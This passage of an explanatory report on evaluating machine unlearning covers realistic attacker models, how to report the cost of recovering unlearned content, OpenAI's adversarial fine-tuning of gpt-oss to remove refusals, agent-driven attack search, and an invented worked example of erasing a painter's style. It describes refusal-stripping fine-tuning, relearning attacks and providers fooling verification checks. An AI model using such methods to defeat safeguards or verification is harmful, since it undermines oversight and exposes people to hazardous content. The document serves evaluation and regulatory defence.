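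A company that runs a service can argue that it doesn't need to find every prompt in advance, because it can watch for a prompt that spreads, block it and close the accounts of people who use it. This argument has some merit, but only if the company notices the prompt and its fix also stops reworded versions. The company can also object to a test that gives the attacker access nobody has, since fine-tuning recovered far more unlearned content than prompts did from some of Che and colleagues' models.

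### Reasonable efforts and realistic attackers

Bogen and colleagues want policymakers to judge companies by their reasonable best efforts instead of requiring perfect results. If a company has removed the specified data and suppressed related outputs as well as it reasonably can, they expect a regulator would not seek massive fines over an output that still resembles the data. The regulator would instead consider whether the company took reasonable steps to put things right. They think technical methods are unlikely to improve much soon, so nobody could meet a demand for perfection.

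For privacy, they expect the test of effort to consider how hard it is to extract the suppressed information, for example in attacks by hired testers. They cite a 2019 judgment about Google in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" access to search results. A standard based on discouragement depends on how much work an attack takes, which a tester can measure.

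A best-efforts standard suits cases in which one leak does limited harm and the company can repair the fault. It suits open-weight releases much less well, because the company can't repair copies on other people's computers. A company might also make an honest effort with a method that researchers have already broken, so regulators should require a test result as well as a record of the work.

A workable rule is to choose the attacker based on how people can access the model and how much harm the content could do, and then report what resources that attacker would need to recover the content. If a chat service's model is supposed to have unlearned a stranger's phone number, the realistic attackers are a curious user and someone with a script, so the test should measure how often the number leaks over many automated attempts. For an open-weight model that could help someone make a biological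 weapon, even a rare and well-funded attacker matters, so the test should include fine-tuning by experts.

### How OpenAI chose an attacker for gpt-oss

OpenAI had to choose a threat model before it released its gpt-oss language models in August 2025. It had filtered hazardous biology from the training data and trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, and it wanted to know what an attacker could still achieve. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

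In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played the attacker themselves. They fine-tuned the larger model to stop refusing, then trained one version to research biology with a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

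Refusals fell to nearly zero. The biology version beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model whose weights are private, by one point on one of four internal benchmarks and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The hacking version improved on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3.

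OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. An internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below that level too. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This test was much more demanding than those in most unlearning studies, and it measured what an attacker could do, regardless of what remained in the weights. It also showed why a description of the training data isn't enough. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction. A buyer who relied on the reduction without testing the model would have overestimated its effect. Much stricter filtering by O'Brien and colleagues did make a difference.

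The test may still have missed the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and they didn't try restoring the documents the filter had removed. They also compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models they had not fine-tuned, which probably made gpt-oss look riskier. They warn against relying only on such comparisons, because successive releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot.

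OpenAI chose what kind of attacker to test against, ran most of the tests and decided whether to release the model. A regulator could use the same method but set the attacker's budget itself and have someone other than the developer check the work.

### How to report the cost of recovery

Let $\tau$ be the leak rate that counts as recovery. The cost of recovery for a model $M$ is the price of the cheapest attack that reaches it:

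$$C_\tau(M) = \min_{a}\,\{\,\mathrm{cost}(a) : \mathrm{leak}(M, a) \ge \tau\,\}$$

A tester can try only some attacks, and someone else may find one that takes less effort, so the reported figure is an upper limit on the effort needed to recover the content. The report should therefore list the attacks the tester tried, including those that failed, and give the effort in more than one unit.

| Unit | Where it is most useful | Main weakness |
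|---|---|---|
| Queries | Services, which can count and limit them | Someone who copies a working prompt needs only one |
| Training examples | Content whose source texts are hard to obtain | The number depends on what the attacker knows |
| Training steps | Comparisons between methods in a laboratory | Thousands of steps may take only minutes |
| Money | Comparisons with an attacker's likely budget | Prices fall, and the figure can leave out skill and data |

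How much of an obstacle a given number of queries presents depends on where the attacker can make them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk discovery by making them on a live system. The number of examples needed for relearning also varies. Feng and colleagues found that it tended to be lower when the examples had the same format as the data used for unlearning, so an attacker who knew that format would have an advantage.

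The tester should also say whether the price of an attack includes the search for a good configuration. *TamperBench* tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. If one run costs $20, the first attacker pays $800 to try all 40, but anyone who copies the best configuration pays $20. The tester should report both figures, because most later attackers would pay the second.

A cost means little without a comparison. Deeb and Roger note that if a model relearns something in a certain number of steps, nobody can tell from that number alone whether the information was hidden or gone. Some defences also slow down fine-tuning without removing anything. A tester can deal with the first problem by dividing the cost by the cost of teaching the content to a retain-only model $M_R$:

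$$\frac{C_\tau(M_U)}{C_\tau(M_R)}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the attacker gains almost nothing by starting from the unlearned model $M_U$. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, relearning biology took 13 million tokens after RMU and 92 million after strict filtering, a ratio of only 0.14. The ratio can't distinguish removal from defences that only slow training, so a high value is better evidence that relearning is slow than that the content is gone.

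### Why a pass should expire

AI agents can now do much of the search for attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining and tuning parts of them. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to search for attacks. When the researchers replayed its attacks on other versions of GPT, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. A person can increasingly leave a computer to do work that once took a specialist weeks.

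Neither study measured the cost of restoring unlearned content, but cheaper searches should lower it. Suppose that recovery costs $C_0$ today, that the cost halves every $h$ months, and that a regulator wants it to stay above $B$. The pass remains valid for

$$t = h\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C_0}{B}\right)$$

If recovery costs $10,000, the required minimum is $1,000 and the cost halves every six months, a passing result stays valid for about 20 months. Nobody has established how fast the cost falls for unlearning, and one new attack could cut it suddenly. A regulator could therefore let results expire after a fixed term, such as a year, and require an earlier test whenever someone publishes a successful attack on the same method or the developer changes the model.

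Defenders can use the same agents. A company that runs a service can attack its own product every week for little more than the price of computing, and fix what it finds. Putting an expiry date on a passed test does less for an open-weight model, because copies stay in use after the date. Its developer needs to pass by a wide enough margin at release that recovering the content will still be expensive several years later.

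### A worked example: an artist's style

Suppose a vendor sells a downloadable image model and says it has "erased" the style of a living painter, Ilse Marrow. A publisher wants to build the model into an illustration tool. The painter and all the figures below are invented.

The publisher first asks what the vendor means by "erased". It might mean that Marrow's paintings no longer influence the weights, that her name no longer produces her style, or that nobody can bring the style back. The publisher's customers will type prompts, and some will fine-tune the model on other artists' work. Because the model is downloadable, the tester also considers someone with the weights, 20 of Marrow's paintings and $100.

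The tester first prompts the model with Marrow's name, the titles of her paintings and descriptions of her style, using each sampler the tool will offer, then repeats the prompts on a compressed copy and on a copy fine-tuned on other painters. Next, the tester uses textual inversion, because it distinguished between Lu and colleagues' erasure methods far better than plain prompts did. Finally, the tester fine-tunes the model on the 20 paintings and asks for subjects Marrow never painted. People who know her work judge the pictures without being told which model made them.

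The ideal comparison would be the same model trained without Marrow's paintings, but the vendor doesn't have one. The tester instead hires five painters with equally distinctive styles, whose work has never appeared online, and runs the same attacks with their pictures. This shows how much of a style the model can learn from the attack itself. The substitute is imperfect because some styles are easier to learn than others, and because even a model trained without Marrow's paintings could have learned part of her style from her imitators.

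Each figure in the table is the share of 400 pictures that the judges recognised as the painter's style.

| Test | Original model, Marrow | Erased model, Marrow | Erased model, unseen painters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 84% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary prompts after fine-tuning on other artists | 85% | 22% | 1% |
| Textual inversion | 88% | 61% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning on 20 paintings | 95% | 93% | 90% |

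The erasure works well on ordinary prompts. Four pictures out of 400 showed the style, so the true rate for similar prompts is probably below about 2.5%. Harmless fine-tuning raises the rate to 22%, which matters to the publisher because customers will do it without meaning any harm.

Textual inversion recovers Marrow's style far more often than it teaches the model an unseen one. By the formula used earlier, the remaining leakage is $(61-18)/(88-18)$, or 61%. This is good evidence that the model kept much of what it had learned about her.

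Fine-tuning works almost as well for painters the model had never seen as it does for Marrow, and the 3-point difference could easily be chance. The result shows that someone with 20 of her paintings can make the model imitate her, but it isn't evidence that the model retained information about her. The difference in cost is clearer. Marrow's style appeared in half the pictures after $1 of computing, while the unseen painters' styles took $4. This suggests that the erased model still gave the attacker a head start, though the attack would be cheap even without one.

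The publisher and a regulator could credit wording like this:

> In December 2026, prompts about Ilse Marrow produced her style in 1% of 400 pictures from the unmodified model. After the model was fine-tuned on other artists' work, the figure was 22%. A person with the weights and 20 of her paintings restored the style for about $1 of computing.

Regulators and deployers should not accept claims that a model has "erased" or "removed" content, or that it "cannot imitate" it. If the publisher offers the model only through a website that takes text prompts and doesn't allow fine-tuning, it can make a stronger claim about that website after testing it with the site's filters on. That claim would not apply to downloaded copies of the model.

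### What should a buyer ask?

Vendors sometimes offer a promise where a buyer needs a test. Houghton (2026), in *Can AI Unlearn Music?*, quotes the music-policy writer Chris Castle, who warns musicians that a contract to remove their works from future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them. A buyer can ask the vendor:

- Does the claim concern the training data's influence, ordinary outputs or a particular attacker?
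- Did the tests cover the version we will run, with our compression, settings and filters?
- Which attacks failed, and have those attacks worked on other models that hide the same kind of content?
- How did a comparison model that never learned the content score?
- What else did the model lose?
- Who ran the tests, when does the result expire, and who must act if the content returns?

### Who should run the tests?

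Developers have the most access and should test first, but their own results are not enough. *Open Technical Problems* notes that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while outside attackers have found the best methods withstand only several hundred. Developers also rarely publish the relevant tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing their models with the safeguards removed. *Open Technical Problems* identifies only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

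An outside tester may also face a developer who cheats. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, assumes a provider who controls the training, can alter the logs and can fine-tune a model just to pass the check. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that such a provider can defeat checks of a model's outputs. Their deception, which made the outputs look as they should after unlearning, succeeded about 97% of the time.

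They then compared the internal signals of the original and unlearned models, using retained data to allow for general changes. This check rejected more than 99% of the deceptive models and was right in 95% to 99% of cases overall. The check requires access to both models' internals, so a regulator would need the power to demand it and some assurance that the provider had handed over the true original. A change in internal signals also doesn't prove that the content is gone. RMU changes them drastically, but Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy.

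For a low-risk claim about a service, a regulator could accept the developer's own tests if the developer publishes its method and lets outsiders repeat the tests. An open-weight release that involves serious hazards needs independent testing, with access to the full weights, before publication, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards. The testers should keep some of their attacks secret, as the UK AI Security Institute did in Che and colleagues' study, so that developers can't train a model to resist only the attacks in the test.
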